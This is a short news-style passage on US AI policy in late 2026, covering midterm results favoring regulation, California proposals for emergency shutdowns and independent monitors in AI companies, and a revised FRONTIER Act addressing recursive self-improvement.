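By late 2026, elections and new evidence seemed to be moving policy more than any meeting of opponents. Leading the Future, the fund that Brockman backed, reported no new donations in its latest quarter, while funds that favor AI safety had become a major force. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that November's midterms had favored candidates who back regulation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals later that month for emergency shutdowns and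 independent monitors inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum national standards and treat recursive self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk. Both followed a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own research, which had alarmed people in AI policy. In the same weeks, safety advocates were fighting over strategy, though they largely agree about the danger.
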